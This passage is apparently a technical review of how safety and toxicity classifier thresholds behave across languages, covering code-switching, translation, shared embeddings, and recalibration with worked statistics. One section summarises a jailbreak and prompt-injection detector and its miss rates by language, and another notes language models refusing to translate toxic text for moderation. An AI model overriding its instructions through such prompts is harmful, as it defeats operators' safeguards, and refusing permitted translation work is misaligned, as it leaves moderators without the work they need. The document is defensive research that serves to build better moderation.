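People who speak several languages often mix them in one message, which is called code-switching. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) tested its effect on a multilingual hate speech classifier trained on English posts, with thresholds tuned on English. They gave the classifier 3,017 test posts in English, in a mix of Tamil and English, and in Tamil alone. The system allowed posts with scores below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a person.

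| Result | English | Tamil–English mix |
|---|---|---|
| Posts sent to a person | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Harmless posts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| Hateful posts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% |

The action changed for 26.5% of the posts. More harmless posts scored above the upper threshold and fewer hateful posts scored below the lower one, so mixing the languages seems to have raised the scores of both groups. Higher thresholds for mixed-language posts would probably undo part of this, if the classifier still ranked the posts well. Results were worse overall for the Tamil versions.

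The lower threshold increases the effect of score shifts on reviewers' workload. At 0.031, a small increase in score can send a harmless post to a reviewer. In a system with a single threshold of 0.5, the same shift might have changed far fewer decisions.

In the Bangla test, by contrast, all three guard models missed slightly more harmful prompts when languages were mixed, so an operator can't assume that code-switching always shifts scores in the same direction. Both studies used artificial mixtures. Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words in each prompt with translations, without following the grammar that people use when they switch languages. Real mixed messages could be easier or harder to classify.

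These results suggest that one threshold per language may not be enough. A threshold fitted on Bangla script would let through far more harmful messages in romanised Bangla, at least with PolyGuard or IndicGuard. The operator would need to detect a message's script as well as its language, and romanised messages may be too short or too mixed to identify reliably.

### Disagreement about what is toxic

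Different labelling standards can also make a classifier appear to shift between languages. Šuppa and Kopčan found that 54% of local toxicity ratings in RTP-LX differed from the English ones. On the five-level scale, 38% of all local ratings were one level away from the English rating and 17% were at least two levels away. Agreement ranged from 23% of texts in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese.

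On average, local annotators rated the toxicity of texts 0.27 levels lower than English speakers did. A classifier that followed the English ratings perfectly would therefore flag some texts that local annotators consider mild, and a higher threshold would reduce those false positives. But many local ratings must have been higher than the English ones, because the average would have fallen by at least 0.7 levels if every difference had been downwards. No single threshold can correct for differences in both directions.

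Culture probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement. Each rating is the median of only three people's judgements, and two groups of three English speakers would also disagree about some texts. Without a second English group for comparison, the 54% figure can't show how much of the disagreement is cultural.

Annotators agreed much more about some harms than others. On three-level scales, local and English ratings matched for 98% of texts on self-harm, 86% on violence and 66% on insults. The self-harm figure may be high partly because few of the texts mention self-harm. Still, a shared standard seems more realistic for violence than for insults, and combining the two into one toxicity score hides that difference.

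Disagreement also leaves the operator with a policy choice. If Slovak speakers consider an insult harmless, the operator can apply their standard, which requires Slovak labels, or keep the English one, which means not judging the classifier by Slovak ratings.

### Translations that distort the test

Most of the parallel tests use translations from English, and the translator affects the result. Du and colleagues gave their 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in a translation by a large language model (LLM). The models were more accurate on the LLM's version in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically detectable in 12 of them.

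| Test | English | Human translation | LLM translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (reading comprehension) | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI (inference) | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

Testing with LLM translations can make a classifier look nearly as good in another language as in English. In Tamil, the drop from English on Belebele was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with LLM translations. LLM translations can also make a classifier look less overconfident. On XNLI in Vietnamese, confidence exceeded accuracy by 8.2 points on human translations but by only 2.4 on LLM translations. An operator who fitted a threshold on LLM translations would probably set it too low for text written by people.

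Du and colleagues suggest that LLM translations stay close to the English original, which makes them easier for these models. Alternatively, some human translations may contain mistakes, which would make the loss look larger than it is. The comparison covers one translator and two tests, neither about safety.

The effect doesn't extend to every machine translation. Across the whole study, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on items the researchers translated with an LLM, 4.1 on human translations and 5.3 on items the test sets' makers had machine-translated. This comparison is rough because the groups contain different tasks and languages. The translation method also affects the safety results, where accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili and only 5 in Tamil. The Swahili toxicity items were human translations and the Tamil ones came from the LLM, so the Tamil result may understate the loss of accuracy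 for Tamil speakers.

A bad translation can remove the harm from a request. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers check 945 translated prompts from MultiJail, a set of harmful requests, and found problems in 11% of them. In one case, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". A classifier that scores the mistranslated request as harmless is right, but the test counts that score as a miss.

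### Which causes a threshold can repair

Zhang and colleagues offer a way to separate effects that apply to a whole language from those that apply to particular messages. They collected 1.9 million replies to MultiJail's requests from 61 configurations of commercial chatbots in ten languages. They then modelled the probability that a chatbot would respond safely:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

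The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the chatbot's general safety, and δ is its extra strength or weakness in the language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to all requests, and τ is the further difficulty it adds to this one. α measures how sharply the request separates safer chatbots from less safe ones.

The study measured refusals, not classifier scores, but the same division helps explain when changing a threshold works. Suppose a classifier gives a harmful English text a raw score of 2.0 and a harmless one 0.5. If both scores drop by 1.0 in another language, as with δ or γ, lowering the threshold by 1.0 restores the original decisions. If the harmful text's score drops by another 2.0, as with τ, it falls to −1.0, below the harmless text's −0.5. No threshold can then block the harmful text without also blocking the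 harmless one.

Without the effects on particular requests (τ), the model's AUC for predicting safe replies fell from 0.940 to 0.888. Requests with a high τ were more common in Javanese and Swahili, and often concerned theft or weapons. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI.

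In 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 versions of Grok, the chatbot failed most often in English. More training text in a language doesn't guarantee safer behaviour in it, because developers also make different choices about what a chatbot should refuse.

The table applies the same distinction to the causes in this section.

| Cause | Can a new threshold repair it? |
|---|---|
| Harm is rarer or more common | Yes, if the operator wants the same certainty before acting and can estimate prevalence. The miss rate will change. |
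| Scores are too high or too low throughout a language | Yes. The original balance of errors returns. |
| The model understands the language poorly | No. It needs a better base model or more training in the language. |
| Messages are romanised or mix languages | Only if the system can recognise them and still ranks them well. |
| Local people are stricter or more lenient overall | Yes, if the operator adopts their standard. |
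| Local people disagree about particular texts | No. The classifier has to learn from local labels. |
| Translations distort the test | No. The operator needs better test texts before fitting a threshold. |

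## Can a shared embedding space or translation into English make one threshold work?

Translation into English comes closer to making one threshold work than a shared embedding space does. In tests on voice assistant requests, translating the inputs nearly removed English's advantage at a fixed threshold. A shared embedding space helps a classifier rank harmful texts above harmless ones in languages it has no labels for, but it doesn't ensure that a score means the same thing in each language.

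### How a shared embedding space works

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual measure of how similar two vectors are is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A multilingual encoder does this across many languages, so an English threat and its Tamil translation should get similar vectors.

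Some of this similarity appears by itself when developers train one model to fill in missing words in many languages. They can strengthen it by showing the model a sentence next to its translation, so that words in one language help it guess the missing words in the other. Another common method trains the encoder to pick out the correct translation of an English sentence from a batch of candidates. The training minimises this quantity:

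loss = −log [ e^(s₁/T) / (e^(s₁/T) + e^(s₂/T) + … + e^(sₙ/T)) ]

Here s₁ is the English sentence's similarity to its correct translation, s₂ to sₙ are its similarities to the other candidates, and T is a constant. Suppose T is 0.1 and two wrong candidates each have a similarity of 0.3. The loss is 0.24 if the correct translation has a similarity of 0.5, and 0.01 if its similarity is 0.8.

This loss depends only on the differences between the similarities, so it stays the same if all three fall by 0.2. Training can therefore succeed even if Tamil sentences end up further from their English versions than French ones do, as long as the correct translation is still the closest.

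The developer then trains a small classifier on the vectors of labelled English texts, leaving the encoder unchanged. In the simplest case, the classifier multiplies each number in the vector *v* by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · v + b)

To score a Tamil message, the system encodes it and applies the same weights. It needs no Tamil labels.

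### Why closeness is not calibration

If a Tamil text's vector differs from its English version's by *d*, the total before conversion changes by w · d. When *d* is about the same for all Tamil texts, their scores shift together, and a new threshold can correct the shift. When *d* varies from text to text, the ranking also gets worse.

A small difference between two embeddings can change the classifier's score a lot. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart. If the weight vector has a length of 10, the weighted sum can change by up to 3.2, which is enough to turn a score of 0.80 into 0.14. This is the worst case, and a difference perpendicular to the weight vector would not change the score at all.

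A classifier can rank texts perfectly within each of two languages and still have no threshold that works for both. Suppose it gives harmless texts 0.1 and harmful texts 0.4 in language A, and harmless texts 0.5 and harmful texts 0.9 in language B. The AUC is 1 in each language, but a shared threshold would have to be at most 0.4 to flag the harmful texts in A and above 0.5 to avoid flagging the harmless texts in B.

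Calculating one AUC over both languages together reveals part of the problem. With equal numbers of each kind of text, a random harmful text and a random harmless one form one of four equally likely pairs:

| Harmful text | Harmless text | Does the harmful text score higher? |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.4) | A (0.1) | Yes |
| A (0.4) | B (0.5) | No |
| B (0.9) | A (0.1) | Yes |
| B (0.9) | B (0.5) | Yes |

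The pooled AUC is therefore 0.75. An evaluator would miss the problem if they saw only the two separate AUCs, and might blame poor ranking if they saw only the pooled figure.

### Toxicity scores from a shared space

In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) describe OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier built on an encoder that covers more than 1,600 languages. They trained it on labelled sentences in 30 languages and tested it on other sentences in the same languages. The AUC ranged from 0.664 to 0.972 across the languages, with a mean of 0.860. Each language other than English and Spanish had only 137 to 245 test sentences, so chance explains some of that range.

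A similar classifier trained only on English and Spanish still had a mean AUC of 0.821, so most of the ranking ability carried over to the other 28 languages without labels in those languages. The quality of the encoder mattered most. Replacing the encoder of MuTox, an older classifier, accounted for 90% of OmniTOX's improvement over it.

These results cover only ranking, and the researchers leave thresholds to be tuned later, possibly for each language. But the pooled AUC of 0.845 is only slightly below the mean for individual languages, which might suggest that the scores are on nearly the same scale across languages.

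However, pooled AUC is not very sensitive to shifts. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of that size could come from languages whose scores typically differ from the average by about a third of a standard deviation. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts in an average language would then flag about 10% in a language where scores are that much higher and about 2% where they are that much lower. This estimate is rough because English and Spanish make up over a third of the test sentences and so have extra influence on the pooled figure. With training on English and Spanish alone, the pooled AUC was 0.793, and the same calculation gives typical shifts of about half a standard deviation.

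The encoder was not specifically trained to preserve differences in toxicity, so a polite remark and an abusive version of it could get similar vectors. No classifier or threshold can fully correct for that similarity.

### Vectors from inside a chatbot

*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) takes its vectors from inside the language model that answers the user, so it doesn't need a separate encoder. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and some layers represent a sentence and its translation more similarly than others do. *OMNIGUARD* scores each layer by the average similarity between English sentences and their translations, minus the average similarity between unrelated sentences. In Llama 3.3 70B, layer 57 of 81 scored highest for natural languages.

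They then trained a small classifier on vectors from that layer, using 2,800 English prompts and their translations. The training covered half of 73 "languages", 20 of which were codes such as base64. The classifier's accuracy averaged 86% over the 53 natural languages. Across four toxicity tests, average accuracy was 73% with layer 57 and 59% with the last layer.

OmniGuard averaged 85% accuracy on English tests translated into the 73 languages, compared with 66% for PolyGuard, but most of that lead may come from tests that contain only harmful prompts. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100% on those tests. Another system in the comparison scored close to 0% on five of the seven tests and about 50% on the other two, as a system that flags almost nothing would if five tests were entirely harmful and two were half harmless. On those two tests, PolyGuard was slightly more accurate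 than OmniGuard, at 78% and 77% compared with 77% and 75%.

Verma and colleagues report accuracy at a single cut-off but don't give its value. Accuracy alone can't show whether the false positive and miss rates at that cut-off were similar across languages.

OmniGuard saves time because it reuses vectors that the chatbot has to compute anyway. On a set of harmful prompts, it took 0.04 seconds, while the fastest separate guard model took 4.85 seconds. An operator can use OmniGuard only with a model whose internal vectors are accessible.

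### Comparing messages with English attacks

A system can also use a shared embedding space without training a classifier. In *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) collected 13,811 English jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Their system compares each incoming message with all of these prompts and uses the highest cosine similarity as the score.

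The researchers tested the system on English prompts and their machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. They refitted the threshold for each language so that the system flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. Two of the four test sets mainly contain prompt injections, which try to override a chatbot's instructions, and the other two contain more varied harmful requests.

| Test set | Threshold in English | Threshold in other languages | Unsafe prompts caught in English | Unsafe prompts caught in other languages |
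|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections, from the same collection as the stored prompts | 0.79 | 0.73–0.75 | 27% | 23–25% |
| Prompt injections, from another collection | 0.68 | 0.66–0.67 | 92% | 79–88% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.81 | 0.74–0.78 | 23% | 14–21% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.81 | 0.73–0.76 | 3% | 5–6% |

English needed the highest threshold on every test set, probably because English messages are closer to the English examples. If an operator used the English threshold for every language, the system would flag fewer messages in the other languages, both harmful and harmless. But the threshold varied more between test sets than between languages, ranging from 0.68 to 0.81 in English alone. An operator who fitted a separate threshold for each language could still choose a poor one if the test texts differed from real messages.

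The main results refit the threshold, so they don't show how well a shared one works. The researchers do propose a shared threshold of 0.66, but don't label any results as using it. One set of results seems to come from about that threshold, judging by the error rates they report at nearby thresholds. These results are for the first test set, with translations by the open model M2M100:

| Language | Harmless prompts flagged | Unsafe prompts missed |
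|---|---|---|
| English | 80% | 2% |
| Russian | 44% | 18% |
| Chinese | 38% | 22% |
| Arabic | 29% | 30% |

If these figures come from a shared threshold, that threshold gave English speakers far more false alarms and let through far more attacks in Arabic. On the second test set, 0.66 is close to every language's own threshold, so sharing it would do much less damage.

### Good ranking with broken calibration

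In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a language model's internal vectors whether the model's answer to a question was correct. In their main experiment, they trained the classifier only on French questions and tested it in five other languages. They measured calibration as well as ranking, but they studied question answering, not safety, and didn't test a fixed threshold.

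The ranking generally got worse as languages became less similar to French, whereas calibration tended to carry over better when the model answered a similar share of questions correctly in both languages. This resembles the effect of prevalence, the share of texts that are harmful, on a safety classifier.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two question sets and use the model's vectors at the end of its answer.

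| Language | Answers that were correct | AUC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 27% | 0.82 | 11% |
| English | 38% | 0.76 | 16% |
| Spanish | 24% | 0.77 | 54% |
| Polish | 26% | 0.74 | 15% |
| Russian | 17% | 0.78 | 11% |
| Japanese | 14% | 0.77 | 49% |

In Spanish, the classifier still ranked answers fairly well, but its probabilities were very inaccurate. Only 24% of the answers were correct and the error was 54%, so the classifier probably gave Spanish answers, on average, a nearly 80% chance of being correct.

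Spanish is also an exception to the researchers' general pattern. The model was about as accurate in Spanish as in French, but calibration failed. Calibration in Russian was as good as in French, even though the model was much less accurate. Similar accuracy and similarity between languages are therefore only rough guides to whether calibration will carry over. An operator who fitted a threshold in French couldn't safely use it in Spanish, despite these similarities.

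### Translating messages at a fixed threshold

If the system translates every message into English first, the classifier reads only English, so its scores no longer depend on how well it aligns different languages. Yao and colleagues tested this with a confidence gate at 0.9. They used OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini to translate their 50,000 non-English voice assistant requests and sent the translations to the same three services. The table shows the effect on coverage, the share of requests handled without a person.

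| Coverage before → after translation | OpenAI | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Swahili | 36% → 58% | 41% → 72% | 48% → 76% |
| Javanese | 27% → 57% | 47% → 73% | 55% → 76% |
| Lowest of the 50 other languages | 27% → 45% | 33% → 57% | 48% → 60% |

Among requests that a model answered correctly in both English and the other language, the average gap in coverage fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4 points.

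The requests were originally written in English, and the translator reproduced the original wording of 18% of them, ignoring capitals and punctuation. But the improvement was about as large without those requests. Translation also helped with requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. It raised coverage from 60% to 78% with OpenAI's model, from 43% to 81% with Microsoft's and from 66% to 85% with Perplexity's. Accuracy also rose by 5 to 22 points.

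English kept a clearer lead when the researchers held the error rate constant instead of the threshold, fitting a threshold for each language so that about 5% of accepted answers would be wrong. Before translation, English coverage was 17.3 to 18.9 points higher than the average of the other languages, depending on the model. After translation, it was still 6.7 to 13.7 points higher. For OpenAI's model, translation didn't detectably improve the other languages' average coverage.

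One likely reason is that translation can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. In Swahili, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5.8% to 7.1% with OpenAI's model and from 4.0% to 6.1% with Perplexity's, though it fell slightly with Microsoft's. When a translation is wrong, the model receives a fluent English sentence with no sign of the error, and it may classify that sentence correctly and with high confidence. Bringing the error rate back to 5% requires a stricter threshold, which sends more requests to a person.

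A mistranslation would be more serious for a blocking gate, because if the translator turns a threat into a harmless sentence, the classifier gives it a low score and the threat gets through. Translation also doesn't correct for differences in prevalence between languages.

### Translating toxic messages

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested translation on toxic texts in 17 languages, but compared only AUC and set no threshold. It paired several translation systems with English classifiers, then compared the best pair with the best classifier run on the original text. Translation gave a higher AUC in 13 of 16 languages when the original-text classifier had been trained on a different kind of text, and in 12 when both approaches used one fixed classifier.

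The table gives the best AUC for eight of the languages. The third column is for classifiers trained on texts from the same source as the test, which existed for only seven languages.

| Language | Original text, classifier trained on other texts | Original text, classifier trained on similar texts | Translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
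| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | – | 0.44 |
| Tamil | 0.42 | – | 0.44 |

Translation's wins in Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, four of the 13, mean little because the AUC was below 0.5 both with and without translation, which is worse than random guessing. The same was true in Hindi and Hebrew, where translation didn't win. The texts for Hindi and the four southern Indian languages come from one dataset, so the labels or the way the researchers used them may explain their low scores. Translation won in nine of the ten languages with an AUC above 0.5, all except Arabic.

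Choosing the best result for each language also favours translation, because there were more translation combinations to choose from. An operator without local labels wouldn't know which combination to pick.

Translation was less successful against classifiers trained on similar texts, beating them in three of seven languages. A good local classifier can therefore be a better choice than translation, as in Russian. But training one requires labeled examples in the local language, and a shortage of these is the main reason to consider translation.

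Language models can also refuse to translate toxic messages. If the system then passes the refusal to the classifier, the classifier scores that instead of the original message. Further training on translation reduced Llama 3.1 8B's refusals in every language, but it improved the AUC in only 11 of the 17, mostly those with plenty of text on the web. An operator could also send refused messages to human moderators, though this would give them more work.

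### What translation costs

Translating every non-English message before classifying it adds delay and costs money. Yao and colleagues translated 50 requests at a time, but a live chatbot can't hold a message until 49 others arrive. A service as large as Perspective API at its peak might need hundreds of millions of translations a day. OmniGuard avoids the expense of translation because it adds only a small classifier to the computation the chatbot already does.

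Translation can also remove evidence that a message is harmful. Many slurs have no direct equivalent in English, and people who post abuse often mix languages or change spellings to avoid detection. Alastruey and colleagues use the term "deleted toxicity" for cases such as a translator replacing a slur with a neutral word. Their tests focus on added toxicity, which the translator introduces, because users complain about it more. Moderation teams need to measure both, since deleted toxicity leads to missed harm and added toxicity leads to false positives.

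Automatic measures of translation quality may not catch these mistakes. Alastruey and colleagues compared such measures with human judgements and found that the measures scored translations too highly when one crucial word was wrong, such as "tomatoes" for "cucumbers" in a Swedish sentence. In a threat or an insult, that one word may be the only sign of harm. The measures were also poor at detecting changes in tone. Such changes can move a classifier's score across a threshold, and they may partly explain the much lower scores that Perspective API gave to translated German tweets.

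Dialects add another difficulty. The Arabic texts in *Translate, then Detect* were tweets in Levantine dialect, which may be one reason translation did worse on Arabic, although the study didn't test this.

Translation is often weakest in the languages where classifiers most need help. The system in *Omnilingual MT* accepts more than 1,600 languages, but its developers estimate that it understands only a little over 400 well enough. In *Translate, then Detect*, translation generally improved the AUC more in languages with more text on the web and better translation systems. But it also raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.99 in Amharic, which had the least web text of the 17 languages. When Llama 3.1 8B itself classified texts as toxic or not, translating them first made it more accurate in six of the seven languages with the least web text.

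Even for simple voice assistant requests, some languages had lower coverage than English after translation. Khmer had the lowest with all three models, 14 to 17 points below English.

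## How is a classifier recalibrated for one language, and how many labels does that take?

An operator recalibrates a classifier for one language by collecting labelled texts in that language and using them to adjust the scores or the threshold. A few hundred labels usually bring the average error rate close to the target, but guaranteeing an error rate takes more. Certifying a false positive rate of at most 1% takes about 300 harmless texts with no false alarms, and may take 2,000 if the classifier makes occasional mistakes.

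Recalibration can correct two kinds of error in the scores. An offset means that all the scores in a language sit too high or too low. A scale error means that they are too extreme or too close to 0.5. Both are easier to see after converting each score *r* to a logit:

z = log [r / (1 − r)]

A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, a score of 0.8 about 1.4, and a score of 0.2 about −1.4. For a guard model, the logit is its raw output for "unsafe" minus its raw output for "safe".

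| Method | What it needs in the language | Corrects an offset? | Corrects a scale error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Harmful and harmless texts | No | Yes |
| Platt scaling | Harmful and harmless texts | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Many harmful and harmless texts | Yes | Yes |
| Refitted threshold | Harmful and harmless texts | Yes, for one decision | Yes, for one decision |
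| Quantile of harmless texts | Harmless texts only | Yes, for the false positive rate | Yes, for the false positive rate |
| Partial pooling | A few texts, plus labels in other languages | Partly | Partly |

None of these methods reverses the order of two scores, so none of them improves the ranking.

### Adjusting the scores

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature *T*:

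new score = σ(z / T)

Here σ turns a logit back into a score. To find *T*, the operator

1. runs the classifier on labelled texts and converts the scores to logits;
2. calculates the new scores for a given *T*, and takes the average of −log(probability of the correct label);
3. searches for the *T* that makes this average smallest.

Temperature scaling pulls scores towards 0.5 when the temperature is above 1 and pushes them away from 0.5 when it is below 1. A score of 0.5 doesn't change at any temperature, which is why temperature scaling can't correct an offset. Suppose a harmful text scores 0.80 in English and a harmless one scores 0.20, and both logits drop by 1 in another language. The scores fall to 0.60 and 0.08. A temperature of 0.28 would bring the harmful text back to 0.80, but it would also push the harmless one down to 0.0002.

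Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the logits:

new score = σ(a × z + b)

The operator fits *a* and *b* the same way as *T*. In the example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 restore both scores.

Isotonic regression recalibrates scores without assuming a formula. The operator sorts the labelled texts by score and gives each harmful text the value 1 and each harmless text the value 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the operator replaces both with their average, and repeats this until the values never fall. Suppose five texts score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the second, fourth and fifth are harmful. The values start as 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and end as 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This method can correct scores that are too high in one range and too low in another, but it needs many labels. In the example, it rates every text above 0.7 as certainly harmful based on only two texts.

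All three methods also fit the scores to the rate of harm in the sample. If half the sample is harmful but much less of live traffic is, the new scores will be too high in live use unless the operator corrects for the difference.

Most published results for single languages concern temperature scaling of decision models. Du and colleagues fitted a temperature for each language on 500 items, which reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1% to 2.9% and left accuracy unchanged. Reusing the English temperature overcorrected and left the models 2.1 points underconfident. No single temperature helped the two models built on Qwen3.5.

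A good result for a whole language can hide large errors on particular topics. Brom and Weigang used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of Laya, a small open model, from 11.0% to 4.5% in Portuguese. ECE on requests about dates and times was still 31%, although ECE tends to be higher in small samples.

Temperature scaling may also be impossible with a commercial service. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and about three quarters of its answers assign exactly 1.00 to one option. The logit of 1.00 is infinite, so dividing it by *T* leaves the probability at 1.00.

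### Refitting the threshold

An operator who only needs to decide whether to block a text can get the same result by moving the threshold instead of recalibrating the scores. For example, with a temperature of 0.5, a threshold of 0.8 on the recalibrated scores blocks the same texts as a threshold of 0.67 on the original scores. Recalibrated scores are still useful if reviewers see them or if several systems apply different thresholds to them.

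To refit a blocking threshold, the operator runs the classifier on labelled texts, calculates the false positive rate and the miss rate at each threshold, and picks one that meets the target. For a confidence gate, the operator picks the lowest threshold at which enough of the accepted answers are correct.

Du and colleagues refitted confidence thresholds for each language, aiming for 95% accuracy. The table shows how accurate the accepted answers were on new items.

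| Labelled items per language | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| None (English threshold) | 92.5% |
| 50 | 93.7% |
| 200 | 94.7% |
| 500 | 94.9% |

The first 200 labels closed most of the gap, but restoring 95% accuracy meant sending more cases to people. Coverage, the share of cases the classifier decided itself, was 85% in English and averaged 73% in the other languages. In Tamil, it fell from 80% with the English threshold to 60% after recalibration.

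### Using only harmless texts

If the operator only wants to control false positives, harmless texts are enough. The threshold is then a quantile of their scores:

threshold = the score that a share α of harmless texts exceeds

With 1,000 harmless texts and a target α of 1%, the operator sets the threshold at the eleventh-highest score, so that ten texts lie above it.

Limiting false positives can take few labels because nearly all ordinary messages are harmless. If 0.5% of messages in a language are harmful, an operator could set the threshold so that the system flags 1% of a random unlabelled sample. The false positive rate would be about 0.5% if the system caught all the harmful messages, and about 1% if it caught none. The operator would still not know what share of harmful messages the system misses.

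Setting one threshold from the pooled scores of all languages is riskier than setting one for each language. Suppose five languages each supply 1,000 harmless texts, and scores in one of them run much higher than in the rest. If the threshold flags 1% of the 5,000 texts, all 50 flagged texts could come from that language. Its false positive rate would then be 5%, while the rate in the other four would be zero.

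A study of watermark detection shows how much this choice can matter. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's text that lets software recognise the text as machine-written. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested six watermarking methods in eleven languages. They set thresholds at a 1% false positive rate on unmarked text, first for all languages together and then for each language separately. The table shows four of their 36 combinations of method and language model. The last two columns give the average share of watermarked texts that the detector caught.

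| Watermark and language model | Average AUC | Shared threshold | Threshold per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Gemma | 0.99 | 0.0% | 79.9% |
| XSIR, Qwen | 0.98 | 21.5% | 79.4% |
| KGW, Mistral | 1.00 | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| EXPEdit, Gemma tuned to follow instructions | 0.62 | 22.5% | 23.7% |

In the first two rows, the detector ranked texts very well, but the shared threshold was too high for most watermarked texts. Someone who looked only at the detection rate would have wrongly blamed the watermark. In the last row, the ranking was poor, so separate thresholds hardly helped. In 27 of the 36 combinations, separate thresholds changed the average detection rate by less than 5 points.

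The Unigram failure came from texts that the language model had sometimes written in the wrong language, rather than from differences between languages. Those texts had raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14 on the detector's scale. After Nemecek and colleagues removed them and reset the threshold, the detector caught 98.7% of watermarked texts, more than it had with separate thresholds. With XSIR, removing such texts made no difference. A few hundred mislabelled or wrong-language messages could similarly distort a safety threshold, so an operator should check what is in the calibration sample before fitting a separate threshold for each language.

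### Borrowing strength from other languages

A threshold fitted on 50 texts is unreliable, but a threshold shared by all languages may be wrong for this one. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

threshold = (n × own threshold + k × shared threshold) / (n + k)

Here *n* is the number of labels in the language, and *k* is the number of labels at which the operator trusts both thresholds equally. Suppose a language's own threshold is 0.60, the shared one is 0.80, and *k* is 200. With 50 labels, the combined threshold is 0.76. With 1,000 labels, it is 0.63, because the language's own threshold gets most of the weight.

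To choose *k*, the operator can take languages with many labels, use only 50 from each, and see which value works best on the rest.

Partial pooling reduces the influence of chance, but it also pulls the thresholds for unusual languages away from the right values. If romanised Hindi needs a threshold of 0.60, a threshold of 0.76 will miss some harmful content. Pooling only languages that are similar or share a script may reduce this error. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, use the same kind of average to steady their estimates of a classifier's accuracy for different groups, but they don't test it on thresholds.

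### How many texts a guarantee needs

Suppose an operator tests a threshold on 100 harmless Tamil messages and sees no false alarms. The true false positive rate could still be 2% or 3%. If the true rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* independent harmless texts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

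With 100 texts, this upper bound is about 3%. To lower it to 1%, the operator needs about 300 texts if there are no false alarms, about 470 if there is one, and about 630 if there are two.

A good classifier can easily fail such a test. If its actual false positive rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 harmless texts without a false alarm. With 2,000 texts, the operator can tolerate 12 false alarms, and the same classifier has about an 80% chance of passing.

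Certifying the miss rate takes fewer texts but more labeling, because the texts must be harmful. To show that a classifier misses at most 10% of hateful tweets, an operator can test it on 29 hateful tweets and confirm that it catches them all. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.11% of Portuguese tweets were hateful, so the operator would have to label about 26,000 random Portuguese tweets to find 29. Even a classifier that misses only 5% of hateful tweets would pass this test less than a quarter of the time.

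### Why fitted thresholds miss their target about half the time

An operator who refits a threshold usually picks the lowest one that meets the target error rate on the labelled sample. The true error rate at that threshold is close to the target, but may be slightly above or below it by chance.

Yao and colleagues measured this by fitting a threshold for a 5% error rate on a random half of their 1,000 requests in each language and testing it on the other half. They repeated this 200 times. The error rate on the test halves averaged 5.1% to 5.2%, depending on the model, but it exceeded 5% in 49% to 53% of the tests. Du and colleagues' 94.9% accuracy with 500 labels is also an average, so many individual thresholds may have fallen short.

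With more labels, the fitted thresholds miss the target by less, but almost as often. They missed it in 54% to 62% of tests with 83 labels per language, and in about half with 500.

Small samples can also make a fitted threshold worse than the one it replaces. In an earlier experiment with OpenAI's service, Yao and colleagues fitted thresholds on 83 requests per language and tested them on 67 others. In Norwegian, 16% of the accepted answers were wrong with the Norwegian threshold and 7% with the English one. In German, the refitted threshold was too strict and handled only 42% of requests, with no errors, while the English threshold handled 76% with 2% errors.

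The refitted thresholds exceeded the 5% target in 17 of the 51 languages, compared with 12 for the English threshold. The English threshold was also unreliable. It was 0.74 when the researchers fitted it on 83 English requests, but would have been 0.52 if they had used the full set of 150.

### Learn then Test

An operator can allow for chance by accepting a threshold only if the sample gives strong evidence that it meets the target. Learn then Test is a procedure that does this. For a confidence gate that promises 95% accuracy, it works as follows:

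1. Before looking at the labelled data, list the possible thresholds, such as 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97.
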